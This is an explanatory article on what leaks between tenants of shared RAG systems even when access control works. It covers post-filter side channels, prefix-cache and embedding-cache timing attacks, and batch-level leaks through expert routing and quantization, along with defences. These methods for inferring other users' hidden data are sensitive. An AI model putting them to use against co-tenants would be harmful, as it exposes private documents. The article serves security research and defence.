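# Leakage that remains after access control in retrieval-augmented systems

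## What can still leak when access control works?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer questions using a store of documents. The system finds passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, so the answer can draw on material that was not in the model's training data. Companies use RAG to let staff or customers ask questions about contracts, support tickets, medical notes and other private files.

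Many of these systems serve several tenants, which are customers, departments or other groups whose data must stay separate. An operator could build a complete copy of the system for each tenant, but *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) notes that the cost then grows with the number of tenants rather than with use. Operators therefore often put everyone's documents in one store and rely on access control to keep each tenant's passages out of the others' results.

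Residual leakage is information about forbidden documents that a party can gain even when access control works and the system returns none of those documents to it. The term does not cover misconfigured filters or malicious prompts that get around a filter, because in those cases access control has failed.

### One chunk on its way to the prompt

Suppose a shipping company's legal department uploads a memo about a plan to buy a rival, Halden Marine. The finance department uses the same document store but isn't allowed to read the memo.

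The system first splits the memo into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. One chunk holds the price and the date of the board's vote. A model called an encoder then turns this chunk into a list of numbers, called its embedding or vector. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Real vectors are long. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on vector database security, uses 768 numbers for each text. The encoder often runs on another company's machines, and it normally needs the chunk in plain text.

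A vector database, which finds the embeddings closest to a given one, stores the vector with a label naming its tenant, here "legal". Arceo and Narsing attach the label when the document enters the system, so that every chunk inherits it. They warn that adding labels later raises the risk of accidentally mixing tenants' data. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, calls all the steps up to this point indexing, which is followed by retrieval and generation.

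Retrieval begins when a finance analyst asks whether the company is buying Halden Marine. The encoder turns the question into a vector, and the database looks for the stored vectors nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the question is q = (4, 3) and the legal chunk is (3, 4). Their dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A finance chunk about the shipping budget at (5, 0) scores 20/25 = 0.80, and a finance chunk about port fees at (0, 5) scores 15/25 = 0.60. Doubling the length of any of these vectors would not change the scores, because similarity depends only on direction.

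The legal chunk ranks first, and the formula doesn't take into account who is asking. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. Eric concludes that a system needs two separate gates, one that removes whatever the user isn't allowed to read and one that ranks the rest.

Computing a cosine for every vector in a store of millions takes too long for a live service, so large vector databases generally use approximate nearest-neighbour search. In one common design, the database links each vector to several of its close neighbours. A search starts at one vector, follows links to vectors closer to the question, and stops when it finds none closer. It compares the question with only a small part of the store, so it sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour. If all tenants share one index, the links can join vectors that belong to different tenants, and the path of one tenant's search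 can then depend on what the others have stored.

In the last step, generation, the system puts the chunks that passed the filter into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may repeat anything it receives, so the system must remove forbidden text before it builds the prompt. If it does, all tenants can share one model.

### Filtering before or after the search

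The tenant filter can run before or after the search. With pre-filtering, the system excludes forbidden documents first and ranks only what the user may read. With post-filtering, the system searches everything and then removes forbidden documents from the results.

Post-filtering is easy to add to a database without its own filter, but it loses results. Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a vector search extension that cannot apply a tenant filter during the search. Their system fetched five times as many candidates as it needed, then dropped other tenants' chunks. Recall, the share of the right chunks that appeared in the top five results, was 1.000 with 100 chunks in the store. It fell to 0.100 at 1,000 chunks, 0.010 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. The forbidden chunks never reached the user, but they crowded permitted chunks out of the candidate list.

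Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, which apply the filter during the search, a technique called predicate pushdown. This gives the user the main benefit of pre-filtering, because forbidden chunks no longer compete for a place in the results, although the database may still pass through hidden vectors to reach permitted ones. They say the choice between the two designs affects recall but not security, because both enforce the filter. Whether they are right about security depends on what counts as a leak.

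### What a leak rate of zero measures

For their main security experiment, Arceo and Narsing built three synthetic tenants named finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens (word fragments), with some deliberate overlap in topic. They sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user's query for engineering documents, to each of four versions of the system. The versions differed in whether they filtered by tenant and whether they ran the cycle of searching and answering on the user's side or on the server, with one version for each combination.

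A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk that the user had no right to see. Without the filter, 98–100% of probes leaked, compared with none when it was on, wherever the cycle ran. The protection added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly for checking the user's identity, while the language model took seconds to answer. In a separate benchmark with artificial vectors, filtering also raised the share of relevant chunks among the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' chunks no longer took up places.

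This is good evidence that a working filter stops the most obvious leak, and that a shared store without one is close to an open store. Three hundred probes without a leak are still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%, but the argument rests more on the design than on the count. If the login service maps users to the right tenants, the document labels are correct and nobody can change them, and the database applies the filter correctly, then the database cannot return a forbidden chunk.

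The same paper's threat model, the list of attackers that a design should withstand, includes malicious tenants, compromised client software and faulty tools. It explicitly excludes side-channel attacks through timing and caches, as well as insiders with access to the infrastructure. The measure of leakage also leaves out side channels, since a probe that returned no forbidden chunk counted as clean even if it took longer than usual or returned fewer results. Zero leaked chunks therefore means only that no forbidden text reached the user through the results.

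### A stricter test

Computer security has a condition that covers the rest, called noninterference. Take a user u and two databases, D and D′, which hold the same documents for u to read and differ only in documents that u may not see. Let u send the same series of queries Q to both, and write O(D, Q) for everything u observes: the chunks, their order, their number and scores, the model's answer and the time each step took. The system passes if

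O(D, Q) = O(D′, Q)

for every such pair of databases and every series of queries. Response times fluctuate and language models choose words partly at random, so in practice the two sides must match in their probabilities and not in each single run.

The shipping company's store fails this test under post-filtering. Let D contain only the two finance chunks, let D′ also contain the legal chunk, and let the system fetch the two nearest chunks before it filters. On D, the analyst receives the chunks on the budget (0.80) and port fees (0.60). On D′, the two nearest chunks are the legal chunk (0.96) and the budget chunk. The filter correctly removes the legal chunk, so the analyst receives only the budget chunk.

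No forbidden chunk came back, so Arceo and Narsing's measure would record a clean probe. But an analyst who knows about the port fees chunk can tell that something hidden took its place, and that it is closer to the question than 0.60. The analyst can ask again about other rivals. If results go missing only for Halden Marine, the analyst has an oracle, a repeatable test that answers a yes-or-no question about hidden data. The answer is only a clue, since the hidden chunk might be an old press clipping about Halden Marine and not a plan to buy it.

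Pre-filtering fixes the list of results here. The system ranks only the finance chunks, so it returns the same two from both databases. Fetching more candidates also helps. If the system collected ten and returned the best two that passed the filter, the legal chunk would not affect the results, but the gap would reappear once nine hidden chunks scored above 0.60.

The trouble comes from competition for a limited number of places. Arceo and Narsing's formal condition for secure retrieval has no such competition. It admits a document d if its relevance to the question exceeds a fixed threshold θ and the policy P permits the user to read it:

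{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

When a system searches only the chunks a user is allowed to read, hidden documents cannot affect which k chunks it returns, as long as each document's relevance score depends only on that document and the question. A system that takes the k nearest chunks from all documents and then removes the hidden ones can return fewer than k, and the user can infer from the missing results that hidden documents matched the question.

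Arceo and Narsing treat the fall in recall from 1.000 to 0.002 as a loss of quality that leaves the security guarantee intact, and under their definition it is. Under noninterference it is also a leak, because what a user received changed with the amount of other tenants' material in the store. Search time changed too, from 3.79 milliseconds at 100 chunks to 11.43 at 50,000. An outsider cannot learn from either figure what any particular document contains. Inferring a fact about one document from such a dependence requires a well-chosen series of queries and a difference large enough to measure.

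Noninterference is a demanding standard because a system fails it if hidden data changes the response time by only a microsecond, a difference nobody could exploit across a busy network. It is most useful for finding every place where hidden data affects what a user observes. Experiments are then needed to measure how much an attacker can learn at each place.

### Who can use what remains

Bodea and colleagues found that leakage can start at many points along the pipeline, and that the starting point determines where a defence has to go. They also found that few of the surveyed papers state which form of data leakage they protect against. This omission matters because three parties can gain from residual leakage, and they see different parts of the system.

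A co-tenant, such as the finance analyst, is a legitimate user of the shared system who has no right to the target data. Co-tenants see only what the service sends them, but they can query as often as the service allows, and in many systems they can add their own documents.

The embedding provider runs the encoder, so it receives the text of each chunk and can read it without an attack. Arceo and Narsing's experiment used an OpenAI model to encode the test documents, which sent their text to an outside company, but they neither consider the embedding provider as an attacker nor explicitly exclude it.

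A storage reader, such as a hosting company, an insider or a thief with a stolen backup, can read the stored vectors directly. The tenant filter doesn't prevent this, because it acts on queries and a storage reader sends none. If the operator stores the chunks' text unencrypted beside the vectors, the storage reader can read that too. The harder case is when the operator encrypts the text or keeps it elsewhere but leaves the vectors readable so that the database can search them. The noninterference test is of little use here, because two databases with different hidden documents hold different vectors, and a storage reader can see the difference immediately. The important question is how much of the text a vector reveals.

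| Channel | Who can use it | What that party observes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-time leakage, while shared systems compute the embeddings | Embedding provider | The plain text of each chunk |
| | Co-tenant | Effects of other tenants' requests on shared parts of the service, such as a cache |
| Filter side channel, when a search runs near hidden documents | Co-tenant | Response times, scores and the number of results |
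| Semantic leakage, from vectors at rest | Storage reader | Stored vectors, from which embedding inversion can reconstruct text |

One company can hold more than one of these positions. A cloud vendor that encodes the chunks and hosts the database is both an embedding provider and a storage reader. A co-tenant who steals a backup also becomes a storage reader.

### The OWASP entry

The best-known public description of these risks is *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes ranked lists of software security risks. It warns of leaks between users who share a vector database and, separately, of attackers who invert embeddings to recover much of the source text. In its example of a leak between groups, one group's embeddings appear in answers to another group's queries, which is a failure of access control. It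 recommends access control within the vector store, checks on incoming data, careful labelling and detailed logs, but none of these makes a stolen vector harder to invert.

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August 2026. It moved vector and embedding weaknesses from eighth place to ninth and brought their description closer to residual leakage. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, the new entry covers systems that search the whole index before applying access control, where the number of results, the spread of scores and the timing can reveal information about other tenants' documents that the system never returns. HackerDNA advises testers to measure all three and to report a successful inference even when no document comes back.

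The drop of one place is weak evidence of how common these leaks are, because community votes made up 75% of the ranking and recorded incidents 25%, and a filter side channel is unlikely to produce a recorded incident. Each query comes from a legitimate user and returns only documents that the user may read, so the retrieval logs that OWASP recommended in 2025 would look like ordinary use unless someone checked for the pattern across many queries.

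## Can one tenant learn what another has sent to be embedded?

Every chunk passes through the encoder before it reaches the database, so the tenant filter offers no protection at this stage. A tenant doesn't see the text that other tenants send to the encoder, but may share a cache with them. If the encoder responds faster to a text whose opening another tenant has recently sent, a tenant can use response times to learn what others are sending.

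### How a shared opening saves time

Most current encoders are transformers, neural networks that process a text's tokens in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw on information from other tokens. To do this, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and its value.

In a decoder-only model, each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two texts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can therefore store the keys and values for those tokens from the first text, reuse them for the second and compute only the rest. This is called prefix caching. The response arrives sooner when the server can reuse stored keys and values (a cache hit) than when it can't (a miss).

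Other encoders, including the BERT family, let every token draw on every other token. Changing the last word then changes the first word's keys and values from the second layer onward, so the server can't reuse its work on a shared opening. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, therefore limits prefix caching in embedding models to those whose tokens draw only on earlier ones (*Features*, vLLM documentation). Decoder-based encoders, such as Qwen3-Embedding (*Pooling models on Trainium*, AWS), usually take the text's vector from the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text.

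The cache works in blocks of tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's own tokens and the previous block's hash. A block therefore matches only if everything before it matches too, and the server caches only full blocks. In vLLM's example, each block holds four tokens, so when a new request shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one, the server reuses the cache for only the first eight.

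### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this effect in September and early October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). Each text was 5,000 random letters long, with one token per letter, so that nobody else could have sent the same opening. To measure a cache miss, they sent a new random text. To produce a cache hit, a victim account sent a text up to 25 times, and an attacker account then sent a text with the same first 95% but a different ending.

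They collected 250 response times for each condition and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of responses that arrive within t seconds. The test finds the largest gap by which hits run ahead of misses:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without caching, both samples come from the same distribution and the gap is small. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the probability of a gap that large without caching was below 10⁻⁸, and they lowered this threshold further when they ran several tests on one service.

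Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of them the cache was shared across all users. At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, they found the shared cache in an embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. The average precision for telling hits from misses was 0.78–0.79 at OpenAI and 0.80 at Azure, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Because hits occurred even when texts began the same way but ended differently, they inferred that the model is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

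At both embedding services, the effect was significant after 25 victim requests but not after one or five. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because each service ran several servers with separate caches and sent requests to them at random. In one series, they sent the same text to OpenAI's encoder 25 times from one account. Six responses took 0.032–0.039 seconds, while most of the others took 0.08–0.13 seconds. The first fast response came on the tenth attempt.

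OpenAI fixed its embedding service after Gu and colleagues reported the problem and before they published. At least five providers, including OpenAI, made changes, so these results describe the services as they were in 2024.

Response times from Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, Google's text-embedding-004 and Mistral Embed showed no sign of caching, even when one account sent the same text again. Response times can fail to reveal a cache, though. DeepSeek's chat service reported cache hits in its responses, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its timing.

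### What a cache hit reveals

If the finance analyst sends the opening of a memo they suspect exists and the response is fast, the hit confirms that someone recently sent a text that began the same way. The analyst doesn't learn who sent it or how it continues.

The attack is also harder against documents being embedded for a RAG system than it was in the audit. An indexing job normally sends each chunk once, not 25 times. Chunks are also often short. When Gu and colleagues varied text length on three chat services, precision was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as the texts got shorter. Arceo and Narsing's test documents had only about 512 tokens. The attacker must also know where a chunk begins, because a guess that starts one word too early matches nothing.

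The audit's average precision of about 0.8 is also higher than most attackers could expect, because half of its measurements came from the hit condition. Suppose a timing test flags half of all hits and 1% of misses. If one guess in ten is right, 10,000 guesses produce 500 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag is right 85% of the time. If only one guess in 1,000 is right, they produce 5 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so a flag is right less than 5% of the time. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache and later attempts can hit that copy.

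Gu and colleagues also considered recovering unknown text one token at a time, by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that produces a cache hit. They could not make this work because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong choice makes every later step wrong.

The attack becomes more realistic when the attacker knows nearly all of the text. Suppose every acquisition memo at the shipping company names the target in its first line and continues with 1,500 tokens of standard legal wording, all in one long chunk. The analyst knows the wording from an old memo, has a list of five rivals, and sends one version of the memo for each. Four versions match the real memo only up to the name, while the version naming Halden Marine matches for another 1,500 tokens. Because the fixed wording comes after the name, a two-word difference may change the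 response time enough for the analyst to measure. Gu and colleagues likewise expect templates with blanks for personal details to be easier targets than free text.

### When many tenants share one key

Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers restricted cache sharing to a single account after the audit. This separates a provider's customers from each other, but the tenants of a RAG system can still share a cache if the operator sends all their chunks under one key, because the provider treats them as one customer.

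Researchers have measured this problem at gateways, services that forward requests from many customers to model providers. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the gateway OpenRouter with models at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Each test used 250 pairs of measurements and texts of 4,096 tokens, with the first 95% shared. When two accounts contacted a provider directly, neither could detect the other's cached text. Through OpenRouter's own credentials, the separation failed:

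| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter customers |
|---|---|
| Groq | Responses reported cached tokens in 100% of tests, but timing did not pass the 10⁻⁸ threshold |
| Fireworks | Timing differed, with p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| OpenAI | 4.8% of responses reported a long cached match |

The OpenAI result is below Fahey's detection threshold, which required cached tokens in more than half of responses. But the texts were random, so even a few matches between accounts suggest some sharing. Accounts were separate again at all three providers when customers supplied their own provider keys.

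*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the step at which a gateway stops distinguishing between customers. In the test, Alice sends a long random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. With an OpenAI model behind five open-source gateways, the numbers of cached tokens were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 each time. Bob's first request reused tokens cached from Alice's, and the 0 for his unrelated text showed that the count was not high for every request. All five gateways also exposed Alice's text when they forwarded to Anthropic. None of them gave each customer a separate provider credential by default.

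On OpenRouter, Sun and colleagues found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 popular chat models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and 4 were not tested. Customers who used their own keys were kept separate, as in Fahey's tests.

Sun and colleagues also recovered more unknown text than the 2024 audit had. On one commercial gateway that reported cached tokens one at a time, they recovered a sequence of eight words, each chosen from a known list of four. There were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences (16 bits), and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. The method can therefore work under favourable conditions, but this is far from reading a document. They calculate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests if each word came from a list of 2,048.

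Coarser reports make recovery harder. If a provider reports cached tokens in steps of g, a match of z tokens appears as g⌊z/g⌋, the largest multiple of g no greater than z. With steps of 128 and a known opening of 1,000 tokens, the report changes only when the match reaches 1,024, so the attacker must get the next 24 tokens right at once. If 23 of them are standard wording, the attacker again has to guess only one token.

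Both studies tested chat models, not embedding endpoints. An embedding service that caches the openings of inputs separately for each account would have the same weakness when tenants share a key, but neither study establishes that today's embedding services do this. A co-tenant also needs to time the encoder, and in a RAG service the response time for a question or an upload usually includes other work, which adds noise.

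Operators who run their own encoder have to consider the cache in its software. MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the problem 2.6 out of 10 (low severity), partly because the attack is complex.

Even without a shared cache, a large upload by one tenant might slow other tenants' requests. Sun and Xiao tested this on chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending either a very long prompt or a 64-token one and timing other requests sent just after it. They scored how well those times revealed which prompt had come first, from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). The upper bounds were 0.019–0.037, within measurement noise. Small installations offer less protection, since earlier laboratory experiments detected cache hits through the delays of other requests.

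### Caches of finished embeddings

A system can also store the finished vector under a hash of the chunk's text. When the same chunk arrives again, the system returns the stored vector and skips the encoder. This works with any type of encoder and with short chunks, but the whole chunk must match exactly. If tenants share the cache, a fast response confirms that another tenant has embedded that text. An attacker could realistically guess the text of a published contract or a form with one blank.

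The coding tool Cursor uses such a cache. Its security page, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a cache on Amazon's servers "indexed by the hash of the chunk". Stribling adds, in *Securely indexing large codebases*, that Cursor lets a new user start from an existing index only if it belongs to a teammate. The server then drops any search result unless the user's computer can prove, with hashes, that it already holds the file. Neither account includes a test for leaks or establishes whether different customers share the cache of vectors.

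GitLab's *Code Embeddings* describes a different design, which computes each chunk's identifier from the project number, file path and content. The same text therefore gets different identifiers in two projects, and a cache keyed on them would not match text across projects.

The closest measurement is in *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026), which examined Engram, an open-source program that stores notes for AI agents. Before saving a note, Engram compared its embedding with those of every user's notes and discarded it as a near-duplicate if the cosine similarity to any of them reached about 0.92. The writer still received a normal confirmation, but a later search of the writer's own notes found nothing. The writer could then tell that someone else had stored something similar.

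With such a check, an attacker's guess doesn't have to match the text exactly, as it would with an exact hash. In the two-dimensional example, the analyst's question and the legal chunk had a similarity of 0.96. If the analyst had saved the question as a note, the check would have discarded the note, even though the question and the chunk use different words. The attacker also doesn't need to time anything.

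Deng reproduced the leak in a software test and fixed it by comparing a new note only with notes its writer is allowed to read. The tests show that the leak existed and the fix works, but they don't measure how often an attacker would guess correctly. A periodic clean-up job in Engram had the same fault, and it could also hide one user's notes because they resembled another's. Engram was designed for a single tenant, so these faults matter mainly to anyone who adapts it for several.

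### Closing the channel

Giving each tenant a separate cache removes the leak. In vLLM, the operator can add a secret value called a salt to each request, and the server includes it in the hash of the first block. Since every later hash depends on the first, requests with different salts never share a block. The operator has to assign the salt based on the tenant's verified identity, because tenants who could choose their own might choose the same one.

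Separating tenants by key is harder with an outside provider, because two keys may share a cache. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI separated caches by organisation and did not let customers open additional organisations on their own.

Separating tenants reduces efficiency more when they have more text in common. vLLM describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". Sun and Xiao found that separating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing on one chat workload and 80.2% on another. When Sun and colleagues modelled requests that began with coding agents' long public instructions, full separation cost 2.29–3.14 times as much as sharing. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them added 1.7–2.5%. Chunks from different tenants seldom begin with a thousand identical tokens, so separation should reduce efficiency less for embedding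 than for these chat workloads, although neither study measured this.

Another approach keeps the shared cache but delays each hit until a miss would have finished. *Mirage* (2026) argues that this is never slower for users than separate caches and frees computing time for other requests. In Sun and Xiao's version, the advantage of a timing test over guessing fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, and the system kept about 98% of its throughput. The delay doesn't hide other signs of a hit, such as the small changes in the vector that Gu and colleagues saw at OpenAI.

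Providers can also remove cached-token counts from responses. At Groq, Fahey found that the counts exposed every hit, while timing did not. But customers use the counts to check their bills, and OpenAI discounted cached tokens by 90% on its GPT-5 models when Fahey wrote. If the discount remains, an attacker can detect a hit from the bill. Sun and Xiao therefore charge a hidden hit as a miss, so the customer loses the discount. Removing server timings from responses would have achieved little at OpenAI's embedding service, where the attack had an average precision of 0.78 with the attacker's own timings and 0.79 with the server's.

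For finished embeddings, the operator can include the tenant's identity in the cache key. The system must then encode a text again for each tenant that uploads it, but most of the benefit of caching may come from reuse within a tenant. Stribling reports that copies of the same codebase within one organisation are 92% similar on average. Reusing a teammate's index cut the wait for a first search from 7.87 seconds to 0.525 seconds for the median codebase, and from about four hours to 21 seconds at the 99th percentile.

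## Can a vector carry traces of other tenants' documents?

A shared cache affects how quickly a vector arrives. It is a separate question whether the numbers in the vector can depend on other tenants' documents. With an ordinary encoder they should not. Let W stand for the encoder's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The encoder turns a text x into the vector

v = f(x; W)

and no other tenant's text appears in the formula. If the weights stay the same and the encoder handles each text alone, the finance analyst's question gets the same vector whether or not the legal department has uploaded its memo.

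*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that five runs on the same texts produced identical vectors under each of eight configurations. Every run used the same inputs, so the test doesn't rule out that a text's vector changes with the other texts processed alongside it. Other tenants' data can also have an effect if the encoder takes other documents as input, if it was trained on tenants' data, or if the database fits its index to everyone's vectors.

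### Texts that share a batch

Encoders usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can process many short texts in about the same time as one. MongoDB's *Token-count-based Batching* (2025) describes a hosted embedding service that batches waiting queries. With one of its models, processing time stayed roughly constant up to about 600 tokens. The service restricts attention to tokens within the same text, which prevents the most direct way one text could affect another's vector.

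A small effect can remain because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A different batch shape can change the order of additions on a GPU, so the last digits of a token's values can depend on which requests run beside it, as *CoRun* (2026) explains.

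These digits depend on the shape of the batch and don't directly encode anyone's words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could use them to infer a provider's batch size or load. The effect may be too small even for that, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size barely changes the values that language models compute while processing a prompt, which is the only step a decoder-based encoder performs.

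### Competition for experts

A larger effect is possible in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To even out the work, some designs cap the number of tokens that each expert processes in a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the cap as

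capacity = round(k · C · B · T / n)

for B texts of T tokens each, n experts, k experts per token and a slack factor C. With two texts of two tokens, two experts, k = 1 and C = 1, each expert has room for two tokens. If all four tokens score highest for the same expert, the first text can take both places. The second text's tokens then skip the experts in that layer, so its output depends on the first text.

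Hayes and colleagues used this effect to change another user's output. They gave Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with eight experts per layer, a prompt asking for 1+1 in a batch with seven texts of their own. After 60 rounds of random changes, their texts filled one expert, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack didn't reveal the other user's prompt. It depended on a cap on tokens per expert, which the researchers had added because Mixtral has none by default, and it failed once the cap reached half the tokens in the batch.

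*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to read another user's prompt in the same batch. The attack uses expert-choice routing, in which each expert processes the tokens in the batch that score highest for it, up to its cap. The attacker first fills an expert until one place is left, then adds a text containing the known part of the victim's prompt and a guess at the next token.

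The attacker runs the batch twice, swapping the two texts the second time, and checks whether the output changes. A correct guess makes the two tokens' scores tie, so the last place goes to whichever token comes first in the batch, and the swap changes the output. Otherwise, the token with the higher score gets the place in either order.

The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 characters from 1,000 common English words, but the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the position of every text in the batch, and could run the victim's text repeatedly. The model consisted of Mixtral's first two layers, with a different routing rule and values rounded to produce ties. Yona and colleagues called the attack infeasible against real systems.

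Confirming a complete guess took only two queries. Even that would be hard against a RAG system, because the attacker needs the same chunk to appear in two batches and the system normally embeds each chunk once.

Both attacks used language models, but embedding models have since adopted mixture-of-experts designs. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (Nussbaum and Duderstadt, 2025) introduced Nomic Embed v2, which sends each token to two of eight experts. *Breaking the Dense Ceiling* (MongoDB, 2026) describes voyage-4-large, a commercial encoder that uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

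In both models, a token's own scores determine its experts, so other tenants' tokens can displace it only if there is a cap on how many tokens each expert accepts. MongoDB tried caps during training, found that tight ones harmed search accuracy, and chose the loosest. It doesn't say whether the live service applies one. The 2024 attacks are therefore a reason to check an encoder's serving settings, but not evidence that either model leaks.

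### A rounding scale shared by the batch

There is more direct evidence for embedding models in the case of dynamic quantization. This technique speeds up a model by rounding its intermediate values to a small set of levels while it runs. With 256 levels, the size of one step is

α = (max − min) / 255

where max and min are the largest and smallest values at that point in the model. The leak arises when the software takes them from the whole batch.

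Suppose the intermediate values for the analyst's text run from 0 to 2.55. The step is 0.01, so the model rounds a value of 1.234 to 1.23. If the legal memo is in the same batch and contains a value of 5.10, the step doubles to 0.02, and 1.234 rounds to 1.24. That difference can carry through to the vector for the analyst's text, even though the text itself hasn't changed.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues searched published models for unintended leaks of this kind. They wrote a program that traces which users' inputs can influence each output, and applied it to 1,680 model files. It proved 361 files free of leakage within a batch, for the input sizes they checked, and found leakage in 269. The cause was an operation that sets its rounding scale from the whole batch. They described the leak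 as potentially difficult to exploit.

The source code of fastembed, an embedding library, confirms that the problem affects encoders. Six of its models use dynamic quantization, including compressed versions of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and nomic-embed-text-v1.5. If a programmer tries to split texts into batches with one of these models, the library stops with an error message that the quantization range adjusts to each batch, "making the embeddings incompatible across batches".

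This warning is about search quality, but it also means that a text's vector can depend on the other texts in its batch. With these models, fastembed processes all the texts in one call together, so if an operator puts several tenants' chunks into the same call, one tenant's chunks can affect the vectors of another's.

In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on three small language models, with one attacker's text and one victim's text in each batch. As the models generated each token, the attacker compared the probability in their own output with the probability that each possible victim token would have caused. Among the runs that finished within four hours, the attack recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens. On encyclopedia text, it needed an average of about 1,000–1,300 guesses per token for the two general-purpose models, compared with about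 25,000 for random guessing.

An encoder processes the whole chunk at once, so an attacker can't work through it token by token in this way. Foerster and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers is a closer comparison. The attacker had to identify which of 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits was in the same batch. When the right picture was among the candidates, the attacker found it in 58 of 60 trials. When the researchers removed it, the attacker identified the right digit only 10–16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

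By analogy, the finance analyst might confirm an exact guess at a chunk but would learn little from a guess that was only close. The analyst would embed a fixed text through the shared service, then run a copy of the encoder on that text alongside each guessed version of the memo. The right guess should reproduce the vector the service returned.

This works only if the service returns vectors and the memo runs in the same batch as the analyst's text. The analyst must also know what else was in the batch, or fill the remaining places with copies of their own text. Differences between machines add noise. When Foerster and colleagues sent one prompt to a language model 20 times through OpenRouter, the probabilities varied between runs.

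Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak. Most programs that serve language models already do this when they round to 8-bit integers, but Foerster and colleagues found that ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and one of vLLM's 8-bit modes use one scale for the whole batch by default. An operator can also fix the scales in advance or put only one tenant's texts in each batch.

### Encoders that read neighbouring documents

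Some encoders are designed to produce vectors that depend on other documents. Morris and Rush (2024), in *Contextual Document Embeddings*, argue that a text's vector should reflect the collection it belongs to. The term "NFL" helps identify a document in a general collection but is of little use in one about American football.

Their encoder works in two stages. A model M₁ first turns a sample of documents d¹, …, dᴶ from the collection D into vectors. A second model, M₂, then reads those vectors together with the tokens of the text x:

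φ(x; D) = M₂(M₁(d¹), …, M₁(dᴶ), E(x₁), …, E(x_T))

Here E(x₁) is the input vector for the first token of x, and so on. The encoder handles documents and questions the same way. The system can compute the sample's vectors once and reuse them for the whole collection.

If the sample comes from a store that tenants share, the formula makes each tenant's vectors depend on other tenants' documents. Experiments are needed to measure how much an attacker could learn from this, and Morris and Rush were studying search quality instead.

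Suppose a simple stand-in for M₂ subtracts one tenth of the sum of the sample's vectors from each text's vector. If the sample contains the finance chunks on the budget (5, 0) and port fees (0, 5), the sum is (5, 5), and the vector for the analyst's question changes from (4, 3) to (3.5, 2.5). If the legal chunk (3, 4) replaces the port fees chunk, the sum is (8, 4), and the question's vector becomes (3.2, 2.6) instead. The real M₂ is a transformer, and its effect is much harder to predict or reverse.

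Pre-filtering doesn't prevent this. It worked in the earlier example because each score depended only on the question and one document. Here, the legal chunk can change the scores of finance's own chunks without being a candidate. An analyst who can see scores or vectors could repeat one question and notice when the operator refreshes the sample. Linking the change to a particular memo would be difficult. If the operator picks 500 chunks at random from 50,000, a given chunk has a 1% chance of being selected, and if it is, its effect is mixed with those of 499 others.

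Someone who can read the storage could also find these traces in the finance department's stored vectors. The traces would remain after the legal department deleted its memo, until the operator re-embedded the finance documents with a new sample.

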